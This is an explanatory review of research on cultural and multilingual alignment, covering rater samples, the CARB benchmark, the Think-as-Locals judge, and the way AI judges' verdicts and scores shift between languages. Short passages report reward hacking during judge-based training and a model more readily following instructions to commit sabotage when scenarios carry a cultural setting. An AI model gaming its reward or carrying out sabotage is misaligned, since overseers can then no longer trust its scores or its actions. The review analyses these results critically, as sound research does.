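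Using GPT-4o as both the person and the judge keeps the experiment controlled, but the experiment shows only that training can recover consistent, simulated preferences. The variety of answers also depends on what the model producing them knows. If it has never learned that a guest should decline a second helping once, asking it for diverse values is unlikely to produce that advice, so local readers will probably not get the chance to choose it.

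### Who did the rating?

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its raters are 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, not the YouGov sample, and two-thirds of their comparisons are in languages other than English. CARE and HelpSteer3 also contain human judgements in several languages, but Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge the same answers for 2,582 prompts, which shows where people disagree.

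All the annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in it. The Hindi judgements therefore include no one who speaks only Hindi. The requirement probably also helps explain why so many annotators are well educated. In India, about 82% had completed post-secondary education, and 69% were men. The team also published a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

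PRISM and compar:IA, a website run by the French government, have different gaps:

| Source | Raters | Language | Recorded background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 people, nationally representative | Five languages | Detailed |
| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 paid annotators | 66% not English | Detailed |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | 99% English | Detailed |
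| compar:IA | Anonymous volunteers | About 89% French | None |

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers online in late 2023. Participants talked to models about anything they liked, their values, or something controversial, and rated the answers with a slider. Only the British and American samples match census figures, and they do so only on age, ethnicity and gender.

Nearly everyone in PRISM used English, so it comes close to varying the country while keeping the language fixed. The ranking of the 21 models changed by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia. But rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a great deal, and people in different regions asked about different things. These shifts are therefore weak evidence of regional taste, and even weaker evidence of what people who would use a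 model in Swahili or Thai prefer.

PRISM gives better evidence of disagreement within one country. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer beside three others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone. The average rating across the whole population was no worse than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who were not white were worse off. An English-speaking majority could similarly leave everyone else worse off without lowering the global average.

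Visitors to compar:IA type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Because visitors write their own questions, the data, unlike a translated prompt set, shows what people ask in French. However, the site's publicity may encourage people to ask about France more than they normally would, and heavy use in schools probably explains why science and education are the largest topics.

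compar:IA requires no account and collects no personal details. That attracts more participants, but researchers can't tell whether a voter is in Lyon, Dakar or Montreal. Termignon and colleagues also warn that volunteers tend to be already interested in AI. If a model ranks higher on compar:IA than on an English-language site, the cause could be different tastes, different questions or different kinds of users. To isolate taste, researchers would have to show both groups the same answers, as the Community Alignment survey did.

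### The same opinion can produce different ratings

Even well-matched samples may use a rating scale differently. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, found an example while translating a questionnaire into Chinese. People rate its ten statements, such as "The system understood my needs", from 0 to 100.

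The researchers compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 who had answered in English, most of them living in Europe. Each person watched a video of one of four systems. Two were designed to show empathy and two were plain apps. The median ratings were:

| System | English questionnaire | Chinese questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Game companion (empathic) | 80.6 | 74.4 |
| Work companion (empathic) | 69.7 | 75.7 |
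| Game app (not empathic) | 34.5 | 60.0 |
| Work app (not empathic) | 14.1 | 58.3 |

Both groups rated the two empathic systems above the plain apps, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the empathic systems. But the work companion scored 56 points higher than the work app in English and 17 points higher in Chinese. A developer who kept every system rated above 50 would reject both plain apps based on the English ratings and accept both based on the Chinese ones.

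A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese respondents gave fewer extremely negative ratings than British ones but about as many extremely positive ones, which would produce this pattern. They also consider two other explanations. The groups came from different recruitment companies, and Chinese viewers may really judge a plain app less harshly.

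Statistical tests indicated that the ten statements measure the same thing in both languages. Such tests can detect a statement that works differently in translation, but they are much less able to detect a habit that raises every rating together. A reluctance to give low ratings would have this effect, because all ten statements are worded positively.

Asking people which of two answers they prefer avoids most of this problem, because each person's choice depends only on their own ordering, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer it. PRISM's sliders do record this, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Their method for ranking models uses a tie threshold of five points, so someone who uses only a narrow part of the slider will produce more ties and have less influence on the result.

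### Judging in a foreign language

Pairwise choices can still change with the language people make them in. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave 725 people the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man to his death in front of it. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 18% chose to push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language.

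If Spanish brought more collectivist norms to mind, people should have pushed more often in Spanish, whatever their native language. The researchers tested this with native speakers of both languages:

| Native language | Would push, reading Spanish | Would push, reading English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

The effect depended on whether the language was foreign, regardless of which language it was. In a less emotional version, where pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person, about 80% chose to pull it, whether the language was native or foreign.

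Costa and colleagues argue that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, replicated the result and found weaker emotions in both dilemmas, but the weaker emotions did not account for the change in judgements. They propose instead that people have less access to social and moral norms when they use a foreign language.

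Later work suggests the effect is much smaller. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it was below the usual threshold for a small effect. The effect also varies with language skill. In Costa and colleagues' study, the increase was 32 points among less proficient speakers and 20 among more proficient ones. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, also point to proficiency and comprehension among Russian speakers. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) examines whether people also feel less certain of moral judgements they make in a foreign language.

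An effect this small is unlikely to distort ratings of travel tips. The risk is greater for advice about manners or family duties if Geipel and colleagues are right about norms, though none of these experiments involved AI answers. A Korean annotator who judges in English might overlook a breach of etiquette that would be obvious in Korean. A developer could test for this by randomly assigning bilingual annotators to one language or the other. The Indian part of the Community Alignment survey can't be used as such a test because participants chose their language, and those who chose Hindi may differ in other ways from those who chose English.

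### When can English speakers stand in for everyone?

For everyday requests with little local content, the survey suggests that Americans' average preferences are a reasonable first guess for the other four countries. The evidence is limited to the values the survey measured and the answers it offered. It does not show how an answer would score on an absolute scale, and it does not cover questions such as how to accept food from an Iranian host. The survey included no African or East Asian countries.

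Even when countries have similar average preferences, people within each country may want different things. Suppose 60% of readers in one country prefer the secular answer to "Help me talk to my mom", and 40% do in another country of the same size. With a single reward model that always scores the secular answer higher, half of all readers would get the answer they prefer. Training a separate model for each country would raise that to 60%, a worthwhile gain, but the other 40% would still get the answer they like less. If 60% preferred the same answer in both countries, as the similar national distributions suggest may be common, both models would score that answer higher, and training them separately would gain nothing.

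One reward model per language would fit readers' preferences even less closely than one per country. A Portuguese model trained on Brazilian judgements would also score answers for readers in Portugal, and an English model would have to score them for readers in both Texas and Tamil Nadu. If all the models were trained on candidate answers with the same bias, they would also fail to capture the same preferences.

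Separate models still make sense where a local norm or fact makes one answer better for nearly everyone in a place. Where readers in the same place disagree, a model needs information about the person asking. Developers can use prompts with ten or more annotators to find the questions that divide people, then train a model to offer alternatives or ask for details. Llama already asked for details by default when it responded to "Help me talk to my mom" by asking what the user wanted to discuss.

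## Can reward models recognise a culturally appropriate answer?

A reward model can only help with local facts and customs if it recognises the answers that fit them. M-RewardBench is a poor test of this because it was translated from English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the CARB benchmark to test it directly. The best models picked the right answer about three times in four. But the answers counted as right come largely from English-language sources and from other AI models, so a high score is weaker evidence of local judgement than it seems.

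### Four answers, one of them right

CARB has 8,576 test sets, each with one prompt and four answers. A conventional reward model passes if it scores the right answer highest, and an AI judge passes if it picks that answer out of the four. Random guessing would give a pass rate of 25%.

The ten "cultures" are really ten languages covering 14 countries. English stands for the United States and Britain, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The others are Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, so nothing represents South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The questions fall into four domains:

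| Domain | Test sets | Source of prompts | A right answer | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 2,080 | Two collections of statements about cultures | Tipping in China is demeaning | Tipping in China shows respect |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | A Japanese speaker rates the benefits of technology at 8 out of 10 | The speaker rates them at 1 |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text | Objects to a user's swearing about an arrest | Joins in |
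| Language | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Translates a passage into Russian using the matching proverb | Translates it word for word |

For the knowledge and values questions, the team gave a strong language model the relevant reference text and had it write the right answer. To get wrong answers, they gave other models reference text about a different culture, so a question about China might come with American or Mexican material. Software then compared the answers with the correct reference text and discarded right answers that differed too much from it and wrong answers that were too similar to it. In the other two domains, models mostly answered without such steering. The team also removed prompts that two older models both got right.

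### Which models did best?

All the leading models date from 2024 or 2025. The table shows the two best AI judges and two of the best conventional reward models, with a selection of languages:

| | Average | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese | German | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (judge) | 76.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 75.9% | 71.5% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 85.3% | 78.4% |
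| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.0% | 75.9% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 74.9% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 71.0% | 77.5% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |

AI judges took seven of the top ten places, though conventional reward models did better in English. Zhang and colleagues credit the judges' stronger language and reasoning skills. However, the judges also had instructions to look for cultural awareness, including local norms and values. The conventional reward models had no such instructions, so the comparison favours the judges.

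The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. The team attributes them partly to a lack of training text, but that can't explain why Qwen3-235B did worse in English than in Thai. The mix of questions is a more likely cause. Qwen3-235B scored lowest in English, Spanish and Arabic, where values questions, the hardest type, make up 39% of the sets, compared with 24% in the other languages.

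Most models scored around 80% on safety, but the Spanish example suggests that these scores measure little cultural knowledge. In it, a user swears about the police arresting a hacker, and the right answer is a polite lecture on respectful language. A reward model can recognise that answer without knowing anything about Spain or Mexico, because developers already train reward models to be generally cautious.

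Values questions have a different problem, which is that the labels treat a national figure as the only acceptable opinion. In the Japanese example, the prompt tells a model to play a Japanese person and say how far it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The answer labelled correct is 8 out of 10, the figure recorded for 1,353 Japanese survey respondents. But some Japanese people distrust technology, and an answer that reflects their view is not culturally inappropriate. Reward models may therefore do badly on values partly because of how the answers are labelled.

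### Who decided which answers were right?

One main source of everyday knowledge is the *Cultural Atlas*, an English-language reference site from Australia. The answer marked correct for the tipping question is GPT-4's translation of a sentence from that site. A reward model that scores this answer higher favours a description of China written for outsiders, which may or may not match what people in China would say.

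Three student annotators, supervised by two experts from a translation company, checked 200 test sets for each culture. The annotators read the source material before judging and had back-translations to help. This makes them good at checking whether an answer matches the source, but less able to show that the source is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report over 80% agreement in the main text, but their detailed results show 81% agreement that the wrong answers were factually wrong and only 72% that the right ones were culturally appropriate. When GPT-4 checked the full benchmark, the figures were 85% and 65%. The wrong answers therefore seem to be labelled more reliably than the right ones. GPT-4's check is also weak as independent evidence, since models from the same family wrote and translated many of the questions.

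Using a single right answer for each culture also hides regional differences. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models on customs in different regions of India, such as avoiding black on auspicious holidays in the west. The models were only 49.5% to 52.6% accurate, often because their answers obscured the regional custom with general statements about India.

### Do CARB scores predict anything useful?

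A developer choosing a reward model wants to know how good a language model trained with it will be. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, using prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They tested the resulting models on BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different cultures, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions in several languages. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

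CARB scores predicted these grades well, explaining over 60% of the variation in them on both tests (r² above 0.6). M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. If this is right, a developer who picks a reward model by its score on a translated general benchmark learns almost nothing about how well it will work on cultural questions.

The published scores support a weaker conclusion. One of the 17 reward models scores 31% on M-RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It also has the same name as another model on the list with quite different scores, so the entry is probably a mistake. Without it, M-RewardBench's r² rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval, while CARB's stays close to two-thirds on both. CARB is still clearly the better predictor, but M-RewardBench, the general benchmark, has some predictive value. Its weaker performance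 is not surprising, since half of its questions are reasoning problems.

The team also compared the benchmarks using best-of-n, where 20 reward models each chose among 16 answers from each of four language models. The team ranked the reward models by the quality of the answers they chose, then compared this ranking with each benchmark's. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order, were between 0.34 and 0.83 for CARB and between 0.02 and 0.41 for M-RewardBench.

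These figures are unreliable because the two comparisons use conflicting results. When Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose among Mistral 7B's answers to BLEnD, it ranked seventh of 20 in the CARB comparison but last in the M-RewardBench one. The two ranks should be the same, because the quality of the chosen answers doesn't depend on which benchmark it is later compared with.

Safety tests show a similar gap between general and culturally specific results. *CuBEs* (2026) measured unwanted behaviour in language models with and without a cultural setting. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 4.67 for following instructions to commit sabotage in the culture-neutral version, but averaged 8.31 when the scenarios had a cultural setting.

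### What if a reward model reads only the surface?

A reward model could do well on CARB by favouring answers that mention the right country in the right language, regardless of whether they are true. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 right answers each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish knowledge questions and altered them in four ways: changing the cultural fact, removing the culture's name, translating the answer into another language, or rephrasing it. A good reward model's score should change a lot when the fact changes and much less otherwise.

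Suppose an invented reward model gives an answer one point for being in Chinese, one for mentioning China and one for a courteous tone. These are its scores for five versions of the answer about tipping:

| Version of the answer | Matches the reference? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in Chinese | Yes | 3 |
| Fact changed: tipping in China shows respect | No | 3 |
| China not mentioned | Yes | 2 |
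| Translated into Spanish | Yes | 2 |
| Rephrased more bluntly | Yes | 2 |

The reward model cannot distinguish the original from the false version, and it scores the false version higher than the three other accurate ones. If used for best-of-n selection, it would often choose a confident, courteous falsehood about China. Training a language model with it would encourage that model to mention China more often, but not more accurately.

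The researchers ran the test on five conventional reward models and five AI judges. The best conventional model and the two best judges were most sensitive to a changed fact. The other seven were more sensitive to surface changes.

Some of those surface reactions are reasonable. A user who asks in Chinese would usually be right to mark down a reply in Spanish, and the team acknowledges that removing the country's name can make an answer less clear. The test also sometimes changes a stereotype rather than a fact. In the published example, a passage about how the Chinese value collectivism becomes one about how they value individualism, so a reward model that had only learned the stereotype would pass.

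In a further experiment, the team used Qwen2.5 7B as the judge while training a language model on cultural questions. The judge's reward rose for about 100 steps and then fell, as did the reward on a separate test set, while the model's output became more random. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. But hacking should keep the score high while quality falls, so a fall in both looks more like unstable training.

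### Writing the criteria before judging

The team proposes Think-as-Locals, which trains an AI judge to write its criteria before it compares two answers. For a conversational question, the judge lists what a good answer needs, weights each criterion and explains why it chose them. It is instructed to include cultural awareness where relevant. It then assesses both answers and picks the better one.

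Reinforcement learning improves the judge with two reward terms. The first is +1 if the verdict $\hat{j}$ matches the label $j$, and −1 if it does not. The second rewards criteria that make the correct verdict more likely:

$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t}\big[\log p(j_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, z) - \log p(j_t \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the judge's written criteria and assessment, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $|j|$ is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the verdict. If the judge gives the correct one-token verdict a probability of 0.5 without writing anything and 0.8 after writing its criteria, the term is log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about 0.47. When the team removed one term at a time, removing the first reduced accuracy the most. The second term mainly kept the written criteria stable.

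Neither term measures whether local people would use those criteria. In one published example, the judge has to decide whether Chinese guests usually arrive on time or slightly late. It weights accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, then asserts that punctuality is the norm. The verdict matches the label, but the criteria would suit a question about any country.

### How much of the gain comes from the training data?

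Think-as-Locals raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Qwen3-235B, a model more than 30 times as large, scored 76.0%.

The training data closely resembled the test. Of about 34,700 training examples, 15,459 were samples that the team had set aside while building CARB. These were not the test questions, but the judge could still learn patterns specific to CARB, such as what an answer looks like when it was written with the wrong reference text.

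A Qwen2.5 7B judge trained on the same data with a rival method, RM-R1, scored 75.5%, which is 12.9 points above the untrained model and 3.3 below Think-as-Locals. RM-R1 therefore achieved about four-fifths of Think-as-Locals' gain, which gives a rough idea of how much the data contributed.

Results with other base models were less impressive:

| Base model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
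|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Gemma, Llama and Mistral improved about as much on the general benchmark as on CARB, so training seems to have made them better judges overall, with little extra benefit for cultural questions. Only Qwen improved far more on CARB than on the general benchmark.

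The next step is to test the trained judge on cultural questions that another team wrote from other sources. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) includes Think-as-Locals in its comparisons, but on general multilingual benchmarks, so it does not provide this test.

### Do good scores carry over to realistic situations?

CARB's wrong answers often state something false about a culture, but mistakes in everyday advice may be harder to see. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on descriptions of social situations that left out the relevant custom. In one, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the custom is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a polite answer that was wrong for the setting, which advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the present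 later in private.

Yuan and colleagues had language models write several answers to each situation and let a reward model pick one. They used two tests. NormCompass, which they built themselves, has 222 situations from 19 cultures and grades from 1 to 5. CultureForest is an earlier test of the same kind with a different scoring system. These are the results with 16 answers to choose from:

| Method of choosing | NormCompass | CultureForest |
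|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Skywork Reward Gemma-2 27B | 3.79 | 56.0 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP-RM 4B | 3.92 | 60.2 |

Skywork and INF-ORM were among the best conventional reward models on CARB. Here they helped a little on NormCompass but did slightly worse than random choice on CultureForest. All seven general reward models in the study did worse than random on CultureForest, and did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from eight. Having more answers to choose from should help a reward model that recognises good ones. If it instead rewards some irrelevant quality, a larger set is more likely to include an answer that has that quality but handles the situation badly.

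The result suggests that a reward model that scores above 70% on CARB may still fail to pick the best of several plausible answers to a realistic problem. It does not contradict CARB's ranking, since the two studies tested different things.

Yuan and colleagues trained their own reward model, CRISP-RM, on cultural situations. Its lead on NormCompass is hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol marked the test, and an AI grader, apparently the same one, labelled CRISP-RM's training data. The grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 compared with 0.70), but CRISP-RM may still have learned the grader's particular biases. Its lead on CultureForest is better evidence, although some of the same researchers also built that test.

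Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. Training Qwen3 4B with a general Skywork reward model raised its NormCompass grade from 3.27 to 3.52 but cut its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0. Training it with CRISP-RM instead raised both scores, to 3.69 and 57.6. The 32-point fall is suspiciously large, especially as the Skywork-trained model improved on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge. That model may have stopped following CultureForest's answer format, a problem that Yuan and colleagues report for one of their own models.

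### Do reward models match real people's choices?

CARB and NormCompass both rely heavily on AI models for their answers and labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements instead. It took PRISM's ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and checked how often a reward model picked the answer a participant had rated higher.

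A small general reward model from the OpenAssistant project did so 58.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% in Mexico to 64.1% in South Africa. Further training on each country's own ratings raised the average to 62.1%, though accuracy rose nine points in Mexico and fell two in South Africa. Some of the improvement may come from learning what PRISM's conversations are like in any country, rather than national tastes.

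Oh and colleagues also trained only on the pairs where local participants had disagreed with the general reward model, reasoning that these show what is distinctive about a country. Accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. Those pairs were only a third to a half of the data, and a reward model that learns to reverse the general model's choices will be wrong about the preferences that people share. Many of the disagreements may also reflect one person's taste or a careless rating.

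The full method keeps these pairs but gives less weight to those where the general reward model strongly preferred the other answer. The best version reached 63.4%, only 1.3 points more than ordinary training on all of a country's ratings. Because PRISM is almost entirely in English, the experiment does not show how well a reward model would judge answers in these countries' other languages.

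## Do AI judges give the same verdicts and scores in every language?

An AI judge can treat languages unequally even when the correct answer doesn't depend on local culture. An answer that gives the boiling point of water correctly in English is still correct in Thai, so a judge that accepts one version should accept the other. Researchers test this with parallel text, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages. If the verdict changes between versions, the cause must be the language, the translation or random variation.

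AI judges from 2024 and earlier often gave different verdicts in different languages. GPT-6.1, a much newer OpenAI model, rarely changes its verdict on exam questions when the language changes. Older judges and reward models also gave the same answers higher scores in some languages than in others. It is less clear whether newer models do this, because the newest models in the main study of this problem date from 2025.

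### How often does a verdict change with the language?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B as judges on parallel text in 25 languages. The text covered five tasks: answering questions about a passage, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges saw one answer at a time and marked it correct or incorrect. In a separate run, they graded it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so an ideal judge would accept them all.

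To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the verdicts in two languages match, and $P_e$ is how often they would match by chance, given the judge's overall acceptance rate. A kappa of 0.3 means that agreement is 30% of the way from chance to perfect. If the judge accepts half of all answers, verdicts would match 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.3 means they match 65% of the time. If it accepts 90%, they would match 82% of the time by chance, and the same kappa means they match 87% of the time.

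Fu and Liu give an average kappa of approximately 0.3. Their detailed results average somewhat less, 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, and its verdicts show how misleading kappa can be here:

| Task | Answers GPT-4o accepted | Kappa | Matching verdicts in two languages (implied by the other columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
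| Mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Translation | 85.9% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Dialogue | 79.9% | 0.37 | 80% |
| Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

In four of the five tasks, GPT-4o's verdict differed between two languages about one time in five, yet kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, ranged from 0.17 to 0.54. The more answers a judge accepts, the more agreement is expected by chance. In the most extreme case, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers about passages and its verdicts matched across languages 96% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14.

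A one-in-five chance of a different verdict is still a serious fault in a judge. But the test contained no wrong answers, so it cannot show whether judges accept more of them in some languages than in others. Some rejections may also be correct, because a human-written summary can be poor.

Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages. On questions about a passage, kappa between English and Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, Llama's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya, which Cohere trained for multilingual use.

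### Are newer judges more consistent?

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, tested judges on 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages from a shorter version of Global-MMLU. The judges saw each question once with the right option and once with a wrong one, so a judge that accepted everything would get only half the verdicts right.

One study compared GPT-6.1 with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and Jev, a cheaper system from TypeSafe AI. Jev outputs a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The version of Jev tested came out in September 2026.

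| Judge | Correct verdicts, all languages | Correct verdicts, English | Correct verdicts, Yoruba | Same verdict as in English | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.6% | 74.9% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 89.9% | 68.8% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

The more accurate judges were also more consistent, partly because a judge that is right 96% of the time in each language can only rarely give conflicting verdicts across languages. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-6.1, because Liu and colleagues let it reason briefly but switched off Qwen's reasoning.

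These kappas are not comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-3.5's 96% agreement gave a kappa of 0.14 on a test with only right answers, while GPT-6.1's agreement of about 98% gave 0.95 on a test where half the answers were wrong. Judges have improved, but much less than the jump in kappa suggests.

Jev and Qwen made different kinds of mistakes. In the seven lower-resource languages, which include Welsh, Burmese and Swahili, 8.3% of Jev's verdicts wrongly accepted an answer that it had rightly rejected in English, compared with 1.0% for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers that it had accepted in English. A judge that is weak in a language can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient.

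GPT-6.1 was consistent, but it was not the best match for human judgements. On MENLO's answers in 47 language varieties, it chose the answer that people had rated higher 72.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for Jev and 74.7% for Qwen. All three judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. At spotting unsupported claims in summaries, GPT-6.1 scored 79.2% and Jev 85.9%.

Part of the small gap on MENLO may come from the scoring method, which gave GPT-6.1 half a point whenever swapping the two answers changed its choice. The scoring method does not explain the larger gap on summaries. Liu and colleagues measured consistency across languages only on the exam questions, so GPT-6.1 could still be less consistent when it judges open-ended answers.

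### The same answers score higher in Hindi than in English

A judge could rank answers identically in every language and still give higher scores in some. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested this with M-RewardBench's parallel text in 23 languages, using the worse answer from each preference pair. Four AI judges graded the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them on their own scales. All eight build on base models from 2024.

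The table shows average grades and scores in selected languages. The researchers put the reward models' scores on a common scale, where positive numbers mean more generous scoring.

| Language | AI judges (1 to 5) | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
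| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The AI judges' average scores differed by about half a point between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with fewer pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of pages was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a language with a smaller share always scored higher than one with a larger share. The relationship was weaker for AI judges.

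The direction is surprising, since models are usually weaker in languages with less training text. Clumsy translation is also unlikely to explain it, because it should lower scores. However, translation might raise the score of the worse answer in a pair by obscuring what made it worse.

"Lower-resource" is a relative term here. The 23 languages include Hindi, Hebrew and Greek, but not Yoruba or Swahili, and one widely used classification counts Hindi as high-resource. Languages in the Latin alphabet also tended to score lower, so the effect of the script is hard to separate from the effect of text volume. The researchers also translated the AI judges' grading instructions into each language, which complicates those judges' results. Reward models received no instructions, so their results are cleaner evidence.

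The researchers repeated the test on two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. On safety questions, the highest and lowest language averages differed by 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.28 for Qwen3. Hindi and Hebrew were again among the most generously graded languages, and English was among the least. The paper describes both judges as frontier models, but OpenAI and Alibaba have since released several newer versions.

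### Why pairwise accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually validate reward models by pairwise accuracy. If a reward model raised the score of every Ukrainian answer by the same amount, that accuracy would not change, but more Ukrainian answers would pass a filter that blocks answers below a certain score.

To measure the effect, the researchers set one cut-off for all languages at the median score, so that about half of the answers passed overall. They then compared how many passed in each language. On safety questions, a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

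| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 93% | 87% |
| Answers above the shared cut-off | 23% | 67% |

The reward model is only six points less accurate in Ukrainian than in English, but almost three times as many answers pass the filter in Ukrainian. One prompt is a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the reward model correctly gives a higher score to the answer that challenges this premise than to the one that accepts it. But the worse answer scores −4.51 in English, where the filter blocks it, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passes.

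The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was widest on a set of difficult chat questions, where it averaged 43 points across the four reward models. The abstract reports this figure alongside pairwise accuracy above 90%, but the detailed accuracy results cover only ordinary chat and safety. Even where accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages, so high pairwise accuracy does not ensure similar acceptance rates across languages.

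Accuracy also varied by language. Another reward model, URM, picked the better chat answer 97% of the time in English but 56% of the time in Hebrew. Often preferring the worse answer is a more basic problem than scoring answers too generously.

These acceptance rates show that a shared cut-off can be much stricter in English than in Ukrainian. They do not measure how many harmful answers a real filter would miss, because a median cut-off lets through half of all answers and a developer who wanted to block harmful content would set a stricter one.

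### Does uncertainty explain the generosity?

The researchers suspected that a model holds answers to a lower standard in a language it finds less predictable. They described the score of answer $i$ in language $\ell$ as a sum of separate parts:

$$\text{score}_{i,\ell} = f(x_i) + \beta\,U_{i,\ell} + b(\ell) + \varepsilon_{i,\ell}$$

The first term, $f(x_i)$, is the score the content would get if language made no difference. $U_{i,\ell}$ is the model's uncertainty about the text, $b(\ell)$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language, and $\varepsilon_{i,\ell}$ is noise.

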